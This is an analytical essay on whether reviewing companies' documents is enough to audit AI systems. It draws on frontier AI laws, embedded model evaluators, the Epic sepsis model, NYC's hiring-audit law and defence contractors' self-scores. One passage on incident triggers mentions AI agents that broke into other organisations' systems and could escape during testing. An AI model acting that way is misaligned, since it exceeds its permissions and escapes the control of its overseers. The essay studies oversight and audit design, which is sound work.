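California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes both laws. A developer could meet all of these duties without letting an outsider query its model.

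Illinois goes further. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, but requiring them to be independent does not guarantee that auditors can query the model, which they would need to do to check whether a company's safeguards stop dangerous answers.

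The federal government tests AI models by agreement with their developers. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The centre can evaluate their models before and after release. This gives officials more access than a process review would, but only to the models of companies that have agreed. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had also prepared a framework for vetting models before release but had decided not to publish it. The public therefore can't judge how demanding the vetting is.

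On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
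- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

None of these layers, as Mascellino describes them, guarantees the external auditor a particular level of access. A company could say it had kept the promise whether it let its auditor attack the model for months or provided only a folder of policies and a few interviews.

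Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. The complaint is still fair, because without such rules the firm that designed a company's controls could also audit them.

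The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has settled those standards, which it will write itself. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

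### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories already have outside evaluators working with them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

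OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These terms look better than those for METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions.

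Evaluators who are always present can notice things that nobody thought to document, but whether they can investigate them depends on the terms of their engagement. An auditor at AAL-3 could examine any area of concern, while an assessor with an agreed scope might need the company's permission to look into a problem outside it.

Redactions described as "narrow" can also remove important evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is METR's assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, much as a process reviewer has to trust a company's. METR has at least shown that it will publish unwelcome findings,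 by criticising one of Anthropic's risk reports.

### When the documents hide the reason to look

The main objection to starting with documents is that a company can avoid deeper scrutiny by leaving out the information that would prompt it. It can do this without lying. For example, a vendor that never compared its system's results for men and women has no gap to report, so its documents raise no concern.

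The review's detection rate is the share of defective systems whose documents prompt a test, multiplied by the share of those in which the test finds the defect. If these shares are 60 per cent and 80 per cent, the review catches 48 per cent of defective systems. A perfect test would raise this only to 60 per cent, because the other 40 per cent are never tested.

A reviewer could also test a random share r of the systems with clean files, which would raise the detection rate to d × [t + (1 − t) × r]. Testing one in ten would raise it from 48 to about 51 per cent. If ten of 100 systems were defective, the reviewer would run about nine extra tests and catch, on average, about 0.3 more defective systems.

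Random tests look more worthwhile once companies know about them. Suppose a provider of a general-purpose model has found a fault that costs €1 million to fix. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, and the test finds 80 per cent of faults, it has an 8 per cent chance of being caught. The maximum fine under the AI Act for such providers is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. At €15 million, the expected fine is €1.2 million, so fixing the fault is cheaper than hiding it. If the fix costs €5 million, hiding the fault is cheaper. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million and the expected fine is €48 million, so it would do better to fix either fault. These figures assume that the Commission would impose the maximum, which it might not.

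Brundage and colleagues propose randomly sampling logs and comparing a company's public and private documents. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason. But they propose these safeguards for the highest levels of assurance, where the auditor already has extensive access. Random checks would probably do more good at the lowest levels, where a reviewer otherwise has little except the company's word.

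Events can also trigger a closer look, however reassuring the documents were. The Commission put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, but by then the agents had already broken into other organisations' systems. Brundage and colleagues would review new releases as well as serious incidents. A release is a better trigger in that it can prompt a review before customers come to harm and is hard for a company to hide, but the review may still come too late for agents that escape during testing. Incident triggers also depend on somebody noticing the incident and reporting it, and a 72-hour deadline does not help if the company never realises that anything happened.

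A whistleblower can give a regulator reason to doubt a company's documents when the documents themselves give none. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build on other providers' models. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers. Facebook's data scientists knew about the problem with angry reactions two years before the public did, so a regulator with a trusted channel might have learned of it much sooner.

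Whistleblowers can report only what they know. If an employee works for the vendor whose managers found the gap and launched anyway, they could send a regulator the memo. But employees of the vendor that never compared the groups have nothing to send, so a regulator would have to test that tool to find the gap.

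## Does a file of documents show how the system behaves?

Starting with documents works only if they show at least roughly how the system behaves. Cen and Alur doubt that they do, while defenders of process review point to faults that auditors have found without running the system. The two sides often have different claims in mind. An audit report may contain dozens of claims, and documents can settle some, support others and provide little evidence about the rest.

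### What documents can settle, support and not reach

Documents can settle claims about the organisation and about the file itself. If the file for the screening tool contains no comparison of men and women, and the vendor can't produce one when asked, the vendor has no test to rely on. If the vendor left blank the form's space for the person responsible for bias, it has named nobody. If one report lists 400 applicants for a test and another lists 4,000 for the same test, at least one report is wrong. An auditor would learn none of this by running the model. Mökander and Floridi describe a board that AstraZeneca set up to review high-risk uses of AI. The board's minutes would show whether it had met and what it had turned down.

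Most of these claims are unfavourable to the company, because a reader can tell from the file when something is missing, but not whether the work behind a completed section was any good.

Documents can help an auditor judge whether a test was competent, but they cannot settle the question. An auditor can check the sample size, the dates, the definition of a favourable outcome and the arithmetic, but will find it much harder to judge the effect of what the company left out. For example, Cen and Alur note that New York's hiring rules forbid auditors to use guesses about the sex or race of applicants who did not state them. An auditor may therefore read that a third of applicants are missing from the comparison and have no way to tell how the tool treated them.

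Documents cannot reach the deployed version's treatment of new cases. AstraZeneca uses language software to sort reports of side effects by severity. Its records could show that staff check the software's work, but not whether next week's report of a dangerous reaction will end up at the bottom of the pile. An auditor with black-box access could write some realistic reports and see where the software put them. (That is still an inference from a sample, though statistical tests can put a limit on the error.)

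Even a true and relevant statement may not describe behaviour well. Developers of language models often publish a "knowledge cutoff", roughly the date of the most recent training data. Cen and Alur warn that a model's knowledge may be much more up to date for some tasks than for others, which a single date can hide.

A process reviewer can check fairly well whether the vendor's test of 400 past applicants found an impact ratio of 0.95, but not whether the tool treats women fairly. Many readers will take the first claim to mean the second, so the wording of a claim matters a great deal.

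### How much a clean file should reassure

How much a clean file changes the chance of a defect depends on how often a review flags defective systems and how often it flags sound ones. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 systems have a serious defect. A process review flags 40 per cent of the defective systems and 20 per cent of the sound ones. A model test flags 85 per cent of the defective systems and 10 per cent of the sound ones.

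| | Defective systems with a clean result | Sound systems with a clean result | Chance that a system with a clean result is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 30% |
| Process review | 180 | 560 | 24% |
| Model test | 45 | 630 | 7% |
| Process review after developers learn to write clean files | 240 | 560 | 30% |

For the process review, the calculation is:

P(defect | clean) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 0.24

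A clean file therefore lowers the chance of a defect by only about six percentage points, while a clean test lowers it by 23. In the last row, developers have learned what reviewers look for, and the review flags 20 per cent of defective and sound systems alike, so a clean file has no value as evidence. The same would be true if the review flagged 40 per cent of both, even though it would still detect 40 per cent of defective systems. A detection rate means little unless the auditor also reports how often the review flags sound systems.

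In this example, a bad file is more informative than a clean one. Of the 260 systems the review flags, 120 are defective, so a flag raises the chance of a defect from 30 to 46 per cent. That is a good reason to use documents to choose which systems to test, but it does little to justify leaving the others untested.

A clean file of documents adds little evidence about how a system behaves once the system has passed a test. If the errors of the two methods are independent, a system that passes both has about a 5 per cent chance of a defect, compared with 7 per cent after the test alone. Documents can still show other things, such as who is responsible for the system.

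Different invented rates would make documents look better or worse. A real case can show why a respectable-looking file may be a poor guide to how the system behaves, though it can't supply the actual rates.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes record-keeping software for hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

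Epic describes each of its models in a "model brief", a document for customers. For the sepsis model, Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the patients' 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 cases, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged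 had sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Its point about the threshold is fair for the false alarms, although a score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The threshold doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

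The main explanation is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

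A later study shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
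| Those made before the criteria and before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

All three AUCs are correct, so a vendor could publish the 0.87 without saying anything false, and a hospital might not realise that, before its doctors had noticed anything, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop is probably because less data is available early in a stay, but that is also when a warning would be most useful.

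### Would a fuller brief have helped?

A file of documents may be incomplete. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 guidelines for documenting clinical prediction models into a list of 220 items. Four reviewers then checked the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely used models, as they stood in March 2021. The median brief covered 39 per cent of the items that applied to it. This figure is probably too high, because reviewers gave credit when in doubt. For example, a brief could get credit for the item on testing the model in a new setting by telling customers to contact a support representative.

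The briefs were good at the basics. All 12 defined the outcome that the model predicted, described the data and reported an AUC. However, only four described a test on outside data, only four gave results for subgroups of patients, and none gave a margin of error for its performance figures. (Epic added margins of error after talking to the researchers.)

None of the 12 briefs gave a margin of error, so a strict reviewer who rejected the sepsis brief for that reason would have had to reject them all. That includes the brief for Epic's deterioration index, which predicts which patients will need intensive care or die. In outside tests, that model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests, so readers can compare each model's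 brief with its performance.

| | Sepsis model, version 1 | Deterioration index |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicable items in the brief: TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting prediction models | 63% | 63% |
| Share of applicable items in the brief: PROBAST, a tool for spotting biased studies | 71% | 69% |
| Share of applicable items in the brief: Model Cards | 47% | 66% |
| AUC that Epic reported | 0.76–0.83 | 0.80 |
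| Pooled AUC in outside tests | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Range across the outside tests | 0.54–0.72 | 0.63–0.85 |

A reviewer using TRIPOD or PROBAST would have had no reason to trust one brief more than the other. The Model Cards guideline would have favoured the more reliable brief, perhaps by luck. Two models are far too few to show that completeness and accuracy are unrelated. Lu and colleagues also warn against reading much into totals, since one missing item may matter more than ten others. But the comparison shows that a brief can be as complete as another and much less reliable.

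The outcome definition was probably the best clue. Someone who knew how hospitals bill for sepsis could have read it and doubted that the AUC would hold up. A competent process review can raise that kind of doubt, which would have been a good reason to test the model. But the reader could not have predicted from the definition that the AUC at Michigan would be 0.63.

No single figure could have been right for every hospital. In the results that Patel and colleagues pooled, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, though all nine would have read the same brief. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that random alerts would have done about as well as the model on some measures in two emergency departments in another county system.

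### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, defines sepsis clinically instead of by billing, and is trained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, while Epic had measured 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests. This time, the vendor's figure would have given a hospital a roughly accurate estimate of performance.

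It would still have lacked some necessary information. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended. Between 13 and 26 per cent of patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis, depending on the health system. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases fell into that gap, so the AUC of 0.82 excludes them.

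The researchers ran the old version on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At the best of the four health systems, it did at least as well as its brief had stated. The brief was roughly right for some hospitals under some definitions, but a hospital could not tell from the brief whether it was one of them. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

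The sepsis model is famous because it disappointed people, so it can't show how often vendors' documents mislead. Patel and colleagues provide slightly broader evidence. Epic's reported AUC was clearly too high for three of the five models with more than one outside study. The gap between the reported AUC and the outside result was small for the readmission model (0.73 against 0.70) and large for the model that predicts death within a year or so (0.89 against 0.76). All of this evidence concerns one vendor, and documents for screening tools or chatbots may be more or less reliable.

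### The police force that could not see the training data

The hospitals had patients' records to compare with the model's scores, but South Wales Police had much less information when it began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned people in public places, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the practice in court.

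British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their work might discriminate. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the force had done enough to find out if its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The vendor said in a witness statement that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but it would not release the details because they were commercially confidential. Bridges' expert said he could not assess the software for bias without the data.

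The force also had records of what the software had done. Over about a year it had raised 290 alerts: 188 for men, of which 124 were false, and 102 for women, of which 84 were false. The court held that the question could not be answered from these figures, because the force had deleted the data of everyone the software did not match and so did not know how many men and women had been scanned.

The missing figure matters because, without it, the same 290 alerts could mean that the software wrongly flagged men at a higher rate than women, or the reverse. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 men and 100,000 women, the software would have wrongly flagged 124 men and 84 women per 100,000. If they had scanned 150,000 men and 50,000 women, the rates would have been about 83 for men and 168 for women, twice as high for women.

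The court ruled that the force had not met its duty because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias. The court accepted that the vendor might have understandable reasons for secrecy, but said that the force could not hand its duty to somebody else. It also noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

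The judgment is therefore about the force's conduct, and the documents were enough to show that the force had not checked the software for bias. It remained unknown whether the software was biased, and the court refused to treat that as a pass. The court was stricter than Canada's questionnaire, which gives the lowest risk score to a department that does not know the answer.

A test on the faces of volunteers whose sex and ethnicity were on record would have been more useful to the force than the training data, and would not have required the vendor to reveal anything. If Cen and Alur are right about model multiplicity, even balanced data would not have guaranteed a balanced model. The National Physical Laboratory later ran such a test on software from the same vendor and published the results in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups when the software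 required a fairly close match, but more false matches for Black people when the police lowered that requirement. A description of the training data could not have revealed this, because the police chose the match threshold.

### When the papers describe an earlier version

A file can also be accurate when it is written but wrong by the time someone relies on it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, although the software involved was ordinary flight-control code rather than AI. Boeing told the US aviation regulator in a safety analysis that the software, called MCAS, could move the plane's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the analysis still contained the old figure and that several of the regulator's engineers did not know about the new one. Anyone reviewing only that document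 would have assessed the plane using the wrong limit. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

AI developers change their systems far more often than Boeing changes its planes. A process reviewer can reduce the danger by asking for the version number and date of each test and comparing them with the version on sale. Even this information is often missing. Lu and colleagues found the model version in only five of the 11 Epic briefs to which the question applied.

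Matching version numbers would not catch every change, because the world can change while the software stays the same. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a change in the mix of patients as one possible cause. A 2019 test of the model itself would also have been out of date. The nurses noticed because they worked with the system every day, which auditors usually don't, whether they review documents or test the model.

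### An experiment that would settle the question

These cases show that documents can mislead, but not how often. To find out, researchers would need one team to review the documents and another to test the models for the same set of systems, with neither team knowing the other's results or which systems were defective. Mökander and Floridi wrote in 2022 that research had yet to establish how effective different auditing procedures were.

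Suppose the researchers collected 200 systems, of which 60 had a serious defect. One team would get only the files and interviews with staff, and another could only query the models. Each would flag the systems it considered defective. If the document team flagged 40 per cent of the defective systems, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 28 to 52 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 40 per cent from 85. The researchers could also use the 140 sound systems to measure how often each team raised false alarms, and so replace the invented rates in the earlier example with real ones.

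Deciding which systems are defective would be difficult. Researchers could plant defects, but these would leave no trace in the developer's records, which would be unfair to the document team. They could use a more thorough model test as the standard, but that would favour the testing team. The fairest standard is probably what happens in use, such as which patients go on to develop sepsis. The researchers would then have to wait for results and choose systems whose mistakes eventually come to light. A tool that screens job applicants would be difficult to study this way, because nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

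The experiment should also test whether developers can learn to write clean files for defective systems. The experimenters could show half of the developers the reviewers' checklist before they prepare their documents. If the document team distinguished defective systems from sound ones equally well in both groups, the worry about clean files would look exaggerated. If it did much worse with the developers who had seen the checklist, that would be a problem for regulators that publish their questions in advance.

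A hospital could run a small version of this cheaply. It could give Epic's briefs to reviewers who had not read the outside studies, ask them which models would fall short of their reported AUC, and compare their answers with the pooled results. But there are too few models to measure a detection rate, and it might be hard to find qualified reviewers who had never heard of the sepsis model.

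## Do organisations answer truthfully and completely?

Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were correct but could still mislead a hospital. A company can also give false answers, leave questions blank or decide that they do not apply to it. Several critics of AI audits consider this the decisive weakness of any review that relies on companies' self-reports.

### The charge of audit-washing

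Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, call the problem "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company audits itself or submits to a weak audit, then takes credit for meeting norms or laws that it may be breaking. They argue that such an audit is meaningless at best, and at worst draws attention away from the harm it should have reduced.

One of their examples comes from privacy settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission, which often require the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping laws. Assessors compare a company with its own goals instead of an outside standard, so Google's assessment may have been true.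 In the same way, a vendor that sets its own minimum impact ratio at 0.7 can truthfully say that a screening tool with a ratio of 0.75 passes.

Facebook's civil rights audit is a weaker example of false assurance, because the auditors criticised the company bluntly in public. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a partner in a law firm. In their final report, in 2020, they called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company's chief operating officer replied that it would adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. Nobody could make Facebook act, and more truthful answers would not have changed that.

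The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to the industry's role in designing audits. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have publicised their own auditing tools and templates. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and praised voluntary frameworks like NIST's. AI Now argues that companies can treat rules about process as a cost of doing business, and that audits without clear standards of harm will probably become a "checkbox" exercise. It contrasts such audits with investigations in which a regulator looks for a particular breach, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithm behind the travel website Trivago.

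The industry's obvious motive isn't evidence that any particular tool is weak. Designing a workable test usually requires help from the people who build the systems. A better sign of trouble would be a company's checklist that omits the faults outsiders have criticised the company for.

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave an older and more general explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread through British public life, but auditors could seldom judge the work of a hospital or university directly, so they examined its systems for controlling that work. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. A clean report could then reassure everyone, whether or not patients or students were better off. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", and they can take place without anyone lying. The AstraZeneca employee who worried that colleagues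 were preparing for the audit for its own sake had noticed something similar.

These critics explain why a company might give poor answers, but not how often companies do. Some of the best evidence on that comes from New York City.

### Employers that exempt themselves

Local Law 144 looks hard to satisfy with unsupported claims, because it requires employers to publish bias audits that go further than a process review and use outcomes, such as who got an interview.

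But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's test. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same screening tool. One lets the score decide who gets an interview, while the other says that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Only the first needs an audit, and the second employer's account of its own recruiters is the reason. (The EU's AI Act at least makes providers put such a judgement on record.)

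In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to count the employers that complied. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about automated tools from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The team emailed employers to check its results, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use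 them for jobs in New York City, so the law did change at least one employer's behaviour.

An employer that gets a bad result has a reason not to publish it. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. Suppose an employer thinks that publishing the ratio would raise its chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by five percentage points. Publishing then has an expected cost of $50,000. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the employer sees a 2 per cent chance of paying that, not publishing has an expected cost of about $11,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of that fine rose above about 9 per cent.

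The published results are consistent with this kind of calculation. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

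In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 bias audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit usually contains many ratios, so this does not directly contradict the earlier count, but it does show that many employers and vendors publish unfavourable ratios. Some suppression of such results still seems likely, but nobody knows how much.

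### What truthful numbers can leave out

Even an employer that publishes everything the law requires may reveal little about its tool. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the ratios left out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown.

The researchers calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. Suppose a tool assessed n known members of a group and selected s of them, and x further applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would satisfy:

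s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If a screening tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, the impact ratio is a reassuring 0.90. But that ratio leaves out another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If they were all women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 54/250 (0.216), if the tool rejected all 50, to 104/250 (0.416), if it selected them all. Compared with the men's rate of 0.30, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.72 or as high as 1.39.

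If all the missing applicants belonged to one group, as this method assumes, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is deliberately extreme and unlikely to be true. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The second figure is more realistic, and it is still high enough to make a reader cautious about a published ratio of 0.85.

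Some audits used weaker data. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the audit reports did so. In some cases the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool scores people. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Several companies that used the same vendor's tools appeared to have posted identical results.

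Vendors sometimes described these audits in sweeping terms. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The rules allowed most of the weaknesses that Gerchick and colleagues found, so stricter enforcement would not remove them.

### When the state checked the city's work

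In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected auditor, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

The contrast is embarrassing for the city, but it does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies were dishonest. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells these audits, explain that the 17 are potential violations concerning matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and how the company published the results. One company could account for several. They also point out that the department found the 32 companies through researchers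 at Cornell University and the ACLU, who had already identified them as having published audits. Neither review could therefore catch an employer that had wrongly exempted itself, because every company in the sample had published an audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find everyone else. State auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better routing would help, but applicants who never learn that a tool scored their application have no reason to call. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) similarly warns employers that structured reviews are often the only way to detect violations.

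The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about, so the city is still unlikely to contact an employer that exempts itself.

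New York's experience is therefore weak evidence against auditing outcomes, but much stronger evidence against letting companies decide, unchecked, whether they need an audit.

The city also relies on its own agencies to say which AI tools they use, and still has no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). In a follow-up audit, which Smart Cities Dive dates to 27 August 2026, the Comptroller found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit of its AI governance. The city answered that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That is probably progress, but the count doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out. As at AstraZeneca, an incomplete inventory need not be a sign of deceit.

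### Defence contractors that score themselves

Cybersecurity offers a rare chance to compare an organisation's score for itself with an outsider's. The US Defense Department requires many contractors to assess themselves against NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five points for most requirements it has not met, so scores can fall as low as −203. Under the contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the contractor reports only the total, not the result for each requirement.

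The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) grades the confidence that each kind of assessment deserves.

| Assessment | Who carries it out | What they examine | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own security plan | Low |
| Medium | Defense Department staff | The contractor's documents, with questions where needed | Medium |
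| High | Defense Department staff | Documents, plus checks and demonstrations of the security measures | High |

The medium assessment is a process review, although the department does not use that term. The department assigns low confidence to a self-score simply because the contractor produced it. Even a document review by the department's own staff does not receive high confidence, which the department reserves for scores based on seeing the security measures at work.

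An organisation's own score can be far from an auditor's. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 out of 110, but an outside auditor later told the company that it had failed to implement 78 per cent of the required measures and that its real score was −142, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. MORSECORP had reported losing six of a possible 313 points, and the auditor found that it had lost 252.

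The company heard about the lower score in July 2022 but kept reporting 104 until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations of fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The case began with a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. The original 104 might have been an honest mistake, but continuing to report it after the audit is much harder to excuse. The government would probably not have discovered this from the company's documents.

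One lawsuit can't show how many contractors inflate their scores, but a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors gives a hint, though it comes from CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that the average self-score rose from 33 to 51 in a year. Over the same period, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 per cent. At the time of the survey, contractors still expected outside assessments to begin in November, which may have led some of them to check their own answers more carefully.

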